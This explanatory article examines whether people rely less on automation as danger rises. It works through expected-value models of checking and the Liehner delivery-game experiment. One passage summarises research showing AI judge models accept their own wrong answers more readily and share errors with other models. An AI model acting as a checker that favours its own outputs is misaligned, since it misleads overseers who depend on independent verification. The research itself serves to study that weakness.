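# Reliance on simple and complex automation when lives are at risk

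## What do reliance, perceived risk and simple automation mean?

Automation is technology that does part of a task a person would otherwise do, such as sensing, deciding or acting. It is common in hospitals, cockpits, control rooms and cars, and the people who work with it have to decide how much to rely on it. Most of the research on how they decide comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines.

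Suppose a hospital doctor has a patient with a blood clot in the lung. The patient needs heparin, a drug that keeps clots from growing, but could die from the clot if the dose is too low or from bleeding if it is too high. Software uses the patient's weight and latest clotting test to recommend a dose. The doctor can order that dose, calculate one by hand and compare the two, or ignore the software.

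It sounds plausible that people in the doctor's position rely less on automation as death or injury becomes more likely, and that people in danger favour simple automation over complex automation. Both claims are about what people do. Whether they are right to do it is a separate question, which depends largely on how the software's mistakes compare with the doctor's own. Neither claim is easy to test, because "rely", "likely" and "simple" can each mean several things, and a study that supports a claim in one sense may be irrelevant to it in another.

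### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish relying on automation from trusting it, although in everyday speech a doctor who orders the dose that software recommends trusts the software. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent, either a machine or another person, to further their aims under conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. Here, uncertainty means that the doctor cannot know in advance whether the dose is right, and vulnerability means that somebody could be harmed if it is wrong.

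Reliance is the behaviour of letting automation act, following its advice, or leaving its output unchecked. Lee and See link trust to reliance using a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a doctor believes that the software got the dose right for the last fifty patients. This belief makes the doctor confident that the software will help with the current patient too, and that attitude is trust. The doctor then intends to order the recommended dose. Ordering it is reliance.

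Reliance depends on more than trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, and others for whom the effort of switching it on outweighs the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also matter. A doctor with six other patients waiting may order the dose that software suggests despite somewhat distrusting it, and a doctor who has prescribed heparin for twenty years may ignore software they think is good. So a fall in reliance does not by itself show that trust has fallen.

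Reliance also comes in degrees. The doctor might order the dose without checking it, order it after checking it against a printed table, or order half of it and repeat the blood test in an hour. Verification means checking the automation's output against other information before acting on it. When somebody reports that people "relied less" in danger, it matters whether they refused the automation's help or accepted it and checked more carefully.

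Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about trust inside organisations, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) attribute much of the confusion in research on trust in AI to using the word for both. They give the example of a driver who says they trust the navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, but then stays on the usual road. The driver's statement expresses an attitude and their choice of road expresses an intention, so the two can differ without the driver lying. From here on, "trust" means the attitude.

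### Risk and three probabilities

*How Can I Trust You?* cites the machine-safety standard ISO 12100 for its definition of risk, which is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The usual way to combine them is to multiply, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a hundred both come to 0.001 expected deaths. People may well feel differently about the two, and "the risk went up" doesn't specify whether the harm became more likely or more severe.

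Some researchers leave severity out. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* contains a measure that is simply a failure rate:

risk of using the automation = tasks failed with the automation on ÷ all tasks done with the automation on

The same fraction for tasks done by hand gives the risk of manual control. Comparing the two is useful because a person who turns the automation off still has to do the task. But if each task counts only as failed or not, a wrong dose of heparin counts the same as a wrong dose of vitamin C. In this form, the automation's risk is one minus its reliability (the share of cases in which it performs correctly), and it does not reflect how much more harm the heparin error could do.

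Three probabilities are easy to confuse here. One is the probability that the situation is dangerous, in the sense that the patient may die whatever dose the software recommends. Another is the probability that the automation fails. The last is the probability that a failure kills. Only the last two enter into the danger of relying on the software without checking it:

P(death through the software) = P(software is wrong) × P(death, if the software is wrong)

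A patient in greater danger can face less risk from reliance on software, as these invented figures show. Patient A is critically ill and has a 20 per cent chance of dying this week. Patient B is stable, with a 1 per cent chance, but had surgery yesterday and would bleed easily. The software recommends a wrong dose for 1 patient in 100. A wrong dose would kill patient A one time in 20 and patient B one time in two. If staff follow the software without checking it, the chance that it leads to the patient's death is 1 in 2,000 for patient A and 1 in 200, or ten times as high, for patient B.

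The three probabilities can also rise together. If patient A is unlike the patients on whom the developers tested the software, it may err more often where mistakes would do the most harm. But the doctor would have to find out whether it does, because knowing that a patient is critically ill isn't enough to determine how often the software errs.

The risk described so far is actual risk. Perceived risk is a person's own judgement of how likely harm is and how bad it would be, which can differ from the actual risk. A doctor who lost a patient to bleeding last month may judge the danger to be high today even though nothing about the ward has changed. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that people generally do not know the actual risk, so they base their decisions on perceived risk.

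In theory, greater perceived risk can lead to either less reliance or more, depending on whether the danger lies in using the automation or in doing without it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman argue that a person takes the chance of depending on someone when trust exceeds the perceived risk, so more perceived risk should mean less reliance. Wisniewski and colleagues, who present their model as a reconciliation of the earlier ones, also weigh trust against perceived risk. But in their worked examples, the risk is what will happen if the driver ignores the navigation system and stays on the motorway, so the worse that prospect looks, the stronger the reason to follow the system.

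### Risk of the situation and risk of the system

*The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* (Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, 2022) separates perceived situational risk, which is how dangerous the situation seems, from perceived relational risk, which is how risky it seems to depend on this particular system. *No Risk No Trust* (2019) uses the same two terms for highly automated driving. A road crowded with cyclists carries situational risk whoever or whatever is steering. Relational risk is the worry that this car, with this software, will mishandle the cyclists.

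In the heparin case, situational risk is roughly the doctor's estimate of the first of the three probabilities. Relational risk covers the other two, the chance that the software is wrong and the harm that would follow. The doctor can think the situation is very dangerous and the software very safe, or the reverse.

Stuck and colleagues report that relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust. This is unsurprising, because believing that a system may well let you down is close to the opposite of trusting it. Situational risk is more useful for testing the claim that danger lowers reliance, because its meaning doesn't imply an effect in either direction. Their model also includes a person's general readiness to take risks, which can differ between two doctors looking at the same patient.

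An earlier, widely used model treats risk as one of many influences on trust. *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), a review of 127 studies, divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on current circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the system or similar ones. Perceived risks and benefits belong to the situational layer, along with factors such as workload and task difficulty.

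Ferronato (2022), in *The Perception of Benefits and Risks as External Variables of Situational Trust*, illustrates this with two failures. Faulty cruise control may get the driver a speeding ticket, while a faulty robotic arm in open-heart surgery may have far worse consequences for the patient. Ferronato adds, following Hoff and Bashir, that circumstances affect both trust and how strongly trust influences behaviour. Danger could therefore change the doctor's opinion of the software, or change only how much that opinion affects what the doctor does.

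Severity also depends on how people use a technology as much as on the technology itself. Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems*, compares two programs that sort images by their content. Hobbyists use one to name plants, while the other checks mammograms for breast cancer. The technology is similar but the consequences of a mistake are not, so stakes and complexity can vary independently. A study of whether danger makes people favour simple automation therefore has to vary them separately.

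### Four stages of automation

Before asking what makes automation simple, it helps to have a way of describing how much it does. The standard one comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who divided the work into four stages, modelled on the way people process information:

1. Acquiring information. The ward software collects the patient's weight and blood tests and puts them on a screen.
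2. Analysing it. The software works out that the blood is clotting more slowly with each test and will soon leave the safe range.
3. Choosing an action. The software recommends a lower dose.
4. Acting. The software resets the pump that delivers the drug.

Automation that covers only the first two stages is information automation, and it leaves the decision to the doctor. Automation that covers the third or fourth is decision automation.

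Automation can have more or less authority at each stage. Ingram traces this idea to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 proposed a scale for how much of a task a computer handles without consulting anybody. For example, a pump that changes the dose and sends a message afterwards has much more authority than one that waits for the doctor to press a button, although both act at the fourth stage. A system can also have high authority at some stages and low authority at others. Ingram's example is face-recognition software that gathers and analyses images by itself but makes only limited recommendations and leaves the final decision to a person. The degree of automation depends on both the stages covered and the authority at each.

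Reliance means different things at different stages. At the first stage, the doctor relies on the software by taking the number on the screen to be the patient's real test result. At the third, the doctor relies on it by ordering the recommended dose, and at the fourth, by leaving the pump to run. A doctor who never lets the pump set the dose may still accept every number on the screen without question.

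### Three meanings of "simple"

Automation can be simple because it does little, meaning its degree of automation is low. A screen that displays test results is simpler in this sense than a pump that sets the dose it delivers.

Automation can also be simple in the sense that a user can understand how it works. Lee and See call this "process" and treat it as one of the main grounds for trust. Operators tend to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms and when those algorithms seem able to do the job. Lee and See also argue that trust guides reliance most when the automation is too complex to understand completely. If a rule fits on an index card, the doctor can work out when it will go wrong, and so has less need to be guided by general trust in it.

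Finally, automation can be simple because it has few functions, which gives the user less to judge. When a system has a dozen modes, people do not always judge each one separately. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for the extent to which a person's trust matches the separate functions and modes of a system. When it is low, a doctor who has seen the software handle heparin well may trust its insulin doses just as much, even though they could be much worse.

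A system can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. A heparin pump might follow a single rule by itself: if the last clotting test was too slow, cut the dose by a tenth, and if it was too fast, raise it by a tenth. A neural network, a program that has learned from many thousands of past patients, might show the doctor only the chance that this patient will bleed. Both have a narrow range of functions. The pump has a high degree of automation and the network a low one, but the pump is easier to explain. Any nurse could do so, while perhaps not even the network's developers could say why it gave this patient a 12 per cent chance of bleeding.

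The network is simpler in the sense that it leaves the decision to the doctor, while the pump's next action is easier to predict. If one doctor comes to prefer the network when a patient's life is at stake, and another comes to prefer the pump, each has moved towards simple automation in one sense and away from it in the other. The results of experiments comparing simple and advanced aids therefore depend on which kind of simplicity the researchers varied.

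None of the three meanings implies that the automation is reliable. The pump's rule is easy to understand partly because it ignores nearly everything about the patient, which may also make its doses worse.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means relying on automation more than its performance warrants, and under-reliance means relying on it less than its performance warrants. The distinction goes back to *Humans and Automation*, in which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the terms "misuse" and "disuse". They associated misuse with failures to monitor the automation and with biased decisions. They also listed risk, trust and mental workload among the factors that can influence whether people use automation, but warned that these factors interact and that large differences between individuals make prediction difficult.

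Lee and See give a real case of each. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley attributed disuse mainly to false alarms. Suppose an alarm catches every dangerous bleed but also sounds for 5 per cent of patients who are not bleeding. If 1 patient in 1,000 has a dangerous bleed, then among 1,000 patients the alarm will sound about 51 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. Staff who learn to ignore it are responding to the false alarms they see, even though it has never missed a bleed. Parasuraman and Riley blamed designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. They used the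 term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people doing it, and they thought abuse could lead to both misuse and disuse.

Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the automation can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Calibration is the fit between a person's trust and the automation's abilities. Good calibration does not guarantee good reliance. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver who judges the navigation system accurately but still follows it when they should not, because they underrate their own ability to find the way.

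A single outcome cannot show that somebody relied too much or too little on automation. If the software gets one heparin dose in a hundred wrong, ninety-nine of every hundred checks the doctor does by hand may change nothing. Checking every dose may still be warranted at that error rate, because a check takes one minute and an error could kill. Checking every dose of vitamin C would probably be a waste of time.

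## When should greater danger make a person rely less on automation?

A doctor who doesn't use dosing software still has to choose a dose of heparin, so the danger of relying on automation has to be compared with the danger of doing the work by hand. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) makes this comparison for tasks in which a person or a machine has to detect a failure. Its method selects whichever has the better expected value, meaning the better average result over many cases, based on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and the consequences of right and wrong decisions. A smaller model of the same kind is enough to work out when danger is a reason to rely less on automation.

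### Comparing automation with manual work

Let *a* be the chance that the patient dies if the doctor relies on the software, and *m* the chance if the doctor works by hand. *L* is the loss from a death, and *b* is the automation's other benefit, such as time saved, in the same unit as *L*. On average, relying costs *aL* − *b* and working by hand costs *mL*. Relying is therefore better when

b > (a − m)L

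If *a* is larger than *m*, the right-hand side grows with *L*, and the doctor should work by hand once *L* exceeds *b* ÷ (*a* − *m*). If *a* is smaller than *m*, the right-hand side is negative, and a larger *L* strengthens the case for the software.

Suppose the software recommends a wrong dose for 2 per cent of patients, doctors working by hand choose a wrong dose for 5 per cent, and a wrong dose kills with probability *h*. If *h* is 0.001, then among 100,000 patients, wrong doses kill 2 with the software and 5 without it, so relying on the software avoids 3 deaths. If *h* is 0.1, wrong doses kill 200 with the software and 500 without it, so relying on it avoids 300 deaths. A doctor who turned the software off because errors had become deadlier would therefore be giving it up when it prevented more deaths.

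The patient's chance of dying whatever the dose does not affect the choice, because it adds roughly the same amount to *a* and *m*.

Suppose the error rates were swapped, so that the software was wrong for 5 per cent of patients and doctors for 2 per cent. With *h* at 0.1, relying on the software would cause an extra 0.003 deaths per patient. If it saved the doctor ten minutes per patient, relying on it would be better only if preventing a death were worth less than 10 ÷ 0.003 minutes, or about 56 hours, of the doctor's time. Hardly anyone would value a life so little, so here danger is a good reason not to rely on the software. The calculation would change if other patients were waiting, because the ten minutes might save one of their lives.

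The benefit *b* can also be negative, for instance if entering the patient's data takes longer than working out the dose by hand. A doctor might reasonably ignore accurate but slow software when errors are harmless and start using it when an error could kill the patient.

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* proposes a simpler comparison, relative risk, which is the automation's failure rate divided by the manual failure rate. The operator has reason to use the automation when the ratio is below 1, and to avoid it or be careful when the ratio is above 1. In the first heparin example the relative risk is 0.4, whatever the value of *h*. This correctly favours the software, but the ratio would be the same whether the software avoided 3 deaths or 300, and it leaves out *b*. *Performance and Relative Risk Dynamics during Driving Simulation Tasks* applies the measure to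 driving data. Data of this kind can be hard to interpret because drivers often choose when to turn the automation on. If they use it mainly on easy stretches of road, it will have a low failure rate even if it drives no better than they do.

### When a check is worth its cost

The doctor can also accept the software's help and check it. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches wrong advice, and *c* the cost of checking. *L* now stands for the average loss from acting on wrong advice, so it rises if such advice kills more often. Without a check the expected loss is *qL*. With one it is *c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking pays when

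q · d · L > c

If *q* is 0.01, *d* is 0.9 and a check takes one minute, checking is worthwhile once *L* exceeds 1 ÷ 0.009, or about 111 minutes of the doctor's time. A wrong dose of heparin could easily do that much harm. Greater danger always strengthens the case for checking, though it doesn't always strengthen the case for doing the work manually.

Checks also vary in strength. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for choosing among them in chains of AI agents, where each agent works on the output of the one before. A stronger check is worth using if the extra effort it takes is no more than the extra loss it prevents. Suppose the doctor can glance at a printed table, which takes 0.2 minutes and catches half of the errors, or recalculate the dose, which takes one minute and catches 90 per cent. The glance is worthwhile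 once *L* exceeds 40. Recalculating is better than glancing only once *L* exceeds 200, so the threshold of 111 holds only if there is no quicker check. The paper also notes that a check removes only the errors already present in what it examines. If nurses often set the pump wrongly afterwards, even a perfect check of the dose has limited value.

A person can act on an alarm, ignore it or go and look. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) gives a rule for choosing among these, assuming that looking always reveals the truth. If every right response gains as much as every wrong one loses, and looking loses half that amount, then looking is best when between 25 and 75 per cent of alarms are true. If the gains and losses from responding are ten times as large and the loss from looking is unchanged, the range widens to between 2.5 and 97.5 per cent. For the bleed alarm that is right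 once in 51 soundings, looking is better than ignoring it if the benefit of catching a bleed instead of missing it is more than 51 times the loss from looking.

Schuler also combined the results of experiments in which people did two tasks at once with an automated aid. People checked the aid less as it became more reliable, which agrees with the model. They tended to follow it without checking once about 70 per cent of its alarms, or 60 per cent of its all-clears, were correct. Schuler considers this appropriate. In the model, however, the point at which people should stop checking depends on the stakes, and anyone who always stopped at 70 per cent would check too seldom when a mistake could kill.

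Catching an error helps only if the person then gets the task right. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) accounts for this and for the effort of redoing the work. If the doctor takes ten minutes to redo a dose and gets it right 95 per cent of the time, the threshold for checking rises from 111 to about 127.

Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts' full diagnosis in 44.7 per cent of cases when working alone and 39.5 per cent with the AI, which matched it in 36.8 per cent by itself. Using the AI cut the clinician's reading time by about a third. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught and corrected only 9.3 per cent of the AI's errors. By their formula, the clinician would have had to detect about 28 per cent to do as well as when working alone.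 In this case high stakes do favour manual work, because the AI's help is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong reading is less than about 19 times the value of the time saved. But the three percentages represent 17, 15 and 14 correct cases, which is too few to show whether this clinician does worse with AI.

The model also separates a worker's own losses from the institution's. A doctor who bears only part of the losses from a wrong dose may check less than the hospital wants, even if the doctor judges the software perfectly.

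### When refusal is better than checking

Greater danger often justifies more checking without justifying a refusal to use the software, even when the software makes more errors than the person. Suppose the software gets the dose wrong for 6 per cent of patients and the doctor for 5 per cent. If the doctor checks the software's doses, catches 90 per cent of the errors and redoes those doses with the usual 5 per cent error rate, just under 0.9 per cent of patients get a wrong dose, compared with 5 per cent when the doctor works alone. If a colleague checked the doctor's manual doses equally well, the manual error rate would fall to about 0.7 per cent. Working by hand would then be slightly safer again, but it would take more staff time.

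In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that act on stored information, such as a shipping address saved sixty days ago. The agent can go ahead, check the address first, or decline and take a fixed penalty. They prove that as an error becomes more harmful, the best choice can move from going ahead to checking, and then to declining without a check.

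For example, suppose the address has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. A check gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and carries a loss of 1, while declining carries a loss of 100. The agent should go ahead if the loss from an error would be less than about 1,300, check if it would be between 1,300 and about 88,000, and decline above that, because an address that passes the check still has a 0.11 per cent chance of being wrong. Checking becomes worthwhile at 1,300 rather than 111 mainly because the check also rejects 10 per cent of correct addresses, and each needless refusal carries a loss of 100.

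This result depends on the loss from declining being fixed. Holding back a parcel causes the same loss however bad it would be to send it to the wrong place. But a doctor who refuses the software still has to treat the patient, and the expected loss from doing so by hand also grows with *L*. Refusal becomes the better choice as danger rises if the alternative is safe, as in a delegation game where doing the task oneself cannot hurt anybody. If the alternative is also dangerous, the doctor again has to compare the software's error rate with their own.

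Wang and colleagues also stress that a check is useful only if its result could change the decision. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives the example of an alert indicating that a container is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is so much more accurate than the operator's own judgement that starting cleaning is the best choice even when the operator thinks the container is not empty. The operator's judgement adds nothing unless a mistaken cleaning would be so harmful that the operator's doubts justify not starting.

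### Uncertain and uneven reliability

These calculations treat error rates as known, but people usually have to estimate them from experience. Some models represent this estimate as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates that narrows as evidence builds up. *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* updates the curve after each success or failure and also allows for forgetting. If a doctor starts out thinking every success rate is equally likely and then sees the software get fifty doses right, she should put the chance that the next one is wrong at 1 in 52, or 1.9 per cent. That is low enough to prefer the software to a doctor with a 5 per cent error rate, but far too high if even 1 error in 1,000 would be unacceptable, and the acceptable rate falls as the stakes rise.

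When a single decision is based on expected value, uncertainty about the software's error rate is not in itself a reason to reject the software. Software that is equally likely to have an error rate of 0 or 4 per cent is as good a choice as software known to err in 2 per cent of cases. Over many patients, uncertainty strengthens the case for checking, because each check also provides evidence about the software. Checking the first hundred doses may be worthwhile even if the chance of catching an error in any one dose would not justify the effort. A hospital that especially wants to avoid a disaster might also prefer the software with the known error rate, since a hidden defect could harm many patients before anyone noticed.

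The case for holding back is stronger when automation gets worse in dangerous conditions. In these invented figures, the software makes about half as many errors as doctors overall, but it is less accurate than they are in the cases where errors are most likely to kill:

| | Ordinary cases (90,000) | Dangerous cases (10,000) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate | 2% | 8% | 2.6% |
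| Doctors' error rate | 5% | 6% | 5.1% |
| Chance that an error kills | 0.001 | 0.1 | |
| Deaths with software | 1.8 | 80 | 81.8 |
| Deaths by hand | 4.5 | 60 | 64.5 |

The best policy here is to use the software for ordinary cases and work by hand in dangerous ones, which brings the total to 61.8 deaths. A doctor is therefore right to rely less on the software in dangerous cases. Doctors also do worse in those cases, so this holds only if the software does worse than they do. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on AI for harder tasks even where the AI was less accurate, and others in which people checked less carefully under heavy mental load or time pressure. People may therefore check least when checking would be most useful.

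### Errors that the check shares

The value of a check depends on *d*, which is easy to overestimate if the check and the software share a weakness. Suppose that 30 per cent of the software's errors come from a wrong weight in the patient's record, and that the doctor uses the same weight to recalculate the dose. The doctor catches none of these errors and 90 per cent of the others, so *d* is 0.63. The threshold for checking rises only from 111 to about 159, but the share of errors the doctor misses rises from 10 to 37 per cent. A doctor worried about a fatal mistake would do better to weigh the patient. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002) is about this problem in people who read X-rays for cancer with a computer's help, and who may miss the same tumours as the computer.

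The problem also arises when one AI model checks another. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced each answer. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models also make similar errors, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

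*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives more encouraging figures. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked work against lists of requirements, their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks. This is compatible with the 2025 study, which measured how often models agreed when both were wrong. Models may seldom fail on the same question but still tend to give the same wrong answer when they do. A second model can therefore be a useful check, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that when two models consistently make the same error, no contradiction reveals it.

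### How published models treat danger

Many published models describe what people do rather than what they should do, and they differ in where they account for danger. In a model by Gao and Lee, described in the review of mathematical models, a person's preference for automation is their trust in it minus their confidence in themselves. This resembles *m* − *a*, the automation's safety advantage. The model has no separate variable for *L*, although the older theory behind it allows for *L* in the payoffs of each option. In the review's own example of a trust formula, trust is higher when the automation is riskier and performs worse. That formula might indicate how much someone must trust a failing system to keep using it, but it would be bad advice about when to rely on one.

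Wisniewski and colleagues, who weigh trust against perceived risk, come closer to the reliance inequality because they compare the likely outcomes with and without the AI. For each case, they consider a range of possible outcomes instead of a single average. In one of their examples, a driver who stays on the motorway will probably reach work slightly early, while the navigation system's route could make the driver early or late. A driver who mainly wants to avoid being late may stay on the motorway even if the other route is faster on average. Likewise, a person who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome may reject automation with the better expected value.

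*PA-User* (2026) describes a simulated reader who can accept, check or discard AI-generated content, depending on trust, the stakes and how much effort the reader has left. The reader always accepts when the stakes are zero, just as nobody in the verification model would check when *L* is zero.

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) use thresholds rather than weighing factors against each other. A driver in their model uses the automation if trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough or mental workload is high enough. They fitted the model to data from 16 people who passed through construction zones in a driving simulator and rated the current risk of an accident. For 13 of them, the model was right more than 80 per cent of the time about whether the automation was on, but for three of those 13 it predicted no change.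 Perceived risk crossed its threshold for five of the 16 people.

The automation in this experiment never made an error, so by the reliance inequality the drivers had no safety reason to turn it off, however dangerous the road looked. Nobody had told them that the automation was error-free, so their caution may have been reasonable given what they knew.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, compare drivers' choices with a calculated best choice. To calculate it, they asked 315 people to rate what they would gain or lose from decisions about routes, overtaking and avoiding collisions, and weighted the ratings by the chance that the car's suggestion was right or wrong. In simulator studies, drivers who had more than 3.5 seconds to decide came close to this best choice. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices, such as avoiding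 a collision whatever the car suggested. Because the calculation accepts people's ratings as given, a driver who exaggerates the harm of a collision can score well while relying on the car too little.

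## Does reliance fall as the chance of death or injury rises?

The reliance inequality shows when danger is a good reason to rely less on automation, but it doesn't predict whether people will. To find out, researchers could vary the chance of a fatal failure that they report to participants, while keeping the automation's error rate and the safety of manual work the same. If they gave some participants a simple aid and others a complex one, they could also test whether danger makes people favour simple automation.

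The evidence on this question is indirect. Researchers have varied who could be hurt, how hazardous a journey is, how serious a decision is and how bad the consequences of an error are. They have mostly studied the choice between simple and complex automation in other experiments. The claim that a higher chance of death makes people both rely less on automation and choose simpler kinds therefore combines separate findings.

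The danger is also mostly imaginary, because researchers cannot risk participants' lives. They usually tell participants a story in which a mistake would hurt somebody, or make them lose money or time when they make a mistake. In one virtual-reality experiment, people worked at a simulated height from which they could fall.

### Deliveries that could hurt somebody

In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) used a computer game in which 43 people each decided 108 times how to deliver a package. They pressed one key to send an automated vehicle or a different key to have the package delivered manually. Manual delivery always succeeded, while the automated vehicle sometimes failed.

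The game showed how many errors the vehicle had made over the distance it had covered, which put its reliability at 60, 80 or 100 per cent. For each delivery, a picture showed whether a failure could harm only the vehicle, somebody else's property, bystanders, or both property and bystanders. The setting was a warehouse with a forklift, a city with a delivery vehicle, or a hospital with a robot taking a liver to the operating room. An adviser, which the game described as an engineer, statistical software or an AI, recommended one of the two options. After each choice, the participant saw the profit or loss, and the game added any injuries to a running count.

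Participants automated 64 per cent of deliveries when a failure could damage only the vehicle, and 73 per cent when it could damage other people's property. They automated 36 per cent when it could injure people, and 42 per cent when it could harm both people and property. The difference between the property and people conditions was large and statistically significant, but adding property damage to the risk of injury made no significant difference. Some participants explained in interviews that the danger to people overshadowed any damage to goods. Participants also said that no amount of money could justify injuring someone.

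The setting had a smaller effect. Participants automated 56 per cent of deliveries in the warehouse, 54 per cent in the city and 52 per cent in the hospital, although only the picture changed and the rules of the game stayed the same. They described the hospital as a fragile place where small mistakes would have dramatic consequences, and thought that warehouse workers would be trained to work around machines. Their choices may therefore have depended slightly on how bad or likely they thought an accident would be.

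### The chance that the vehicle fails

The pictures changed the kind of harm, which is closer to severity than to probability. The vehicle's reliability is a better guide to probability, because an automated delivery could injure someone only if the vehicle failed. Across all kinds of risk, participants automated 89 per cent of deliveries when the vehicle had a perfect record, 45 per cent when its reliability was 80 per cent, and 27 per cent when it was 60 per cent.

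Liehner and colleagues also found that the effect of risk depended on reliability. Every combination of conditions came up equally often, so their published averages are enough to work out how often participants used vehicles with perfect and imperfect records:

| What a failure could harm | Perfect record | 60 or 80 per cent reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Only the vehicle, or other people's property | 97% | 54% |
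| People | 83% | 13% |
| People and property | 80% | 23% |

When nobody could get hurt, reliance was 43 percentage points lower for vehicles that sometimes failed than for vehicles that had never failed. The gap was 70 points when a failure could hurt people and 57 points when it could harm both people and property. This is good evidence that reliance falls as the chance of injury rises, at least in this game. Participants usually chose automation near people when the vehicle had never failed, so they were not simply refusing to use it there.

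Participants used even a vehicle with a perfect record less often when people were nearby. A perfect record doesn't guarantee that the next delivery will succeed, and participants may have accepted that uncertainty when only a crate of goods was at risk, but not when a bystander could be hurt.

However, the game told participants how often the vehicle failed but not how often a failure would injure someone. At 60 per cent reliability, a participant could have put the chance of injury at 40 per cent by assuming that every failure would hurt someone, or at 4 per cent by assuming that one in ten would. Liehner and colleagues also included harm to someone's mind or emotions in their definition of personal risk. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to possible injury, but not how they would respond if the chance of death rose from, say, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

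### A manual option that never hurts anyone

The manual option in the game was completely safe, which made caution easy to justify. The strength of the case for caution also depended on what each option paid. An automated delivery earned between $2,000 and $5,000 if it succeeded. Liehner and colleagues set the manual profit by multiplying the automated profit by the vehicle's reliability, then alternately adding and subtracting 10 per cent.

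Suppose an automated delivery earns $3,500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the vehicle is 80 per cent reliable. Automation then earns $2,800 on average. If the manual option pays 10 per cent less than that, automation earns $280 more per delivery. If one failure in ten injures someone, 1 in 50 automated deliveries will cause an injury. Automation is the better choice only if preventing an injury is worth less than 50 × $280, or $14,000. If the manual option pays 10 per cent more than automation, there is no reason to automate.

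Most people would want to pay more than $14,000 to prevent a serious injury, so participants who took the story seriously were right to prefer manual delivery. Participants automated 13 per cent of the deliveries in which an unreliable vehicle could injure someone, which was, if anything, too many. In terms of the reliance inequality, the automation was more dangerous than the manual option whenever it could fail, so a greater loss from failure always favoured manual delivery. A doctor who rejects dosing software, or a driver who takes over from an automated car, does not have a safe alternative like manual delivery. The experiment did not test whether people would still avoid automation if they might injure somebody by doing the job themselves.

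The manual option paid more in about half the trials, so turning down the vehicle with a perfect record was often the more profitable choice. This complicates Liehner and colleagues' suggestion that participants who turned it down may have been relying too little on automation. Somebody who cared only about average profit would have automated about half of the deliveries at every level of reliability. Participants' choices depended much more on the vehicle's record, which suggests that many of them wanted to avoid failures whatever the effect on profit.

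The results for property are harder to explain. Participants automated more when other people's goods were at risk (73 per cent) than when they were not (64 per cent), although the possibility of damage should have made them automate slightly less. In interviews, they said that property damage was negligible and that they often took more risk when only goods were in danger. This might explain why reliance did not fall, but it doesn't explain why it rose. The planned statistical comparisons did not test the increase by itself, so it may be due to chance. Participants relied less on automation when a failure could harm people, but the experiment doesn't support a general rule that people rely less on it whenever a failure could do more harm.

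Comparing the advisers gives a little evidence about simple and complex aids. Participants reported following the statistical software, the AI and the engineer about equally, between 49 and 50 per cent on average. The effect of danger on their decisions to automate did not differ significantly between advisers. But the advisers differed mainly in their labels and icons, and participants never had to understand how any of them worked. People might react differently if the AI's advice were harder to check than the software's.

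Liehner and colleagues recruited a small, young sample, with an average age of 25, through personal and online networks. Each participant also saw every kind of risk many times, so some may have noticed bystanders appearing in and disappearing from the picture, guessed that the bystanders were supposed to matter, and chosen the manual option partly to look responsible. The effect could be smaller in a real warehouse, where bystanders are always around and managers want packages to move quickly.

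### Hazardous routes

In a study by Perkins and colleagues (2010), participants planned a route with the help of decision automation, and a cover story described driving hazards along the way. Participants relied less on the automation when the story's hazards were greater.

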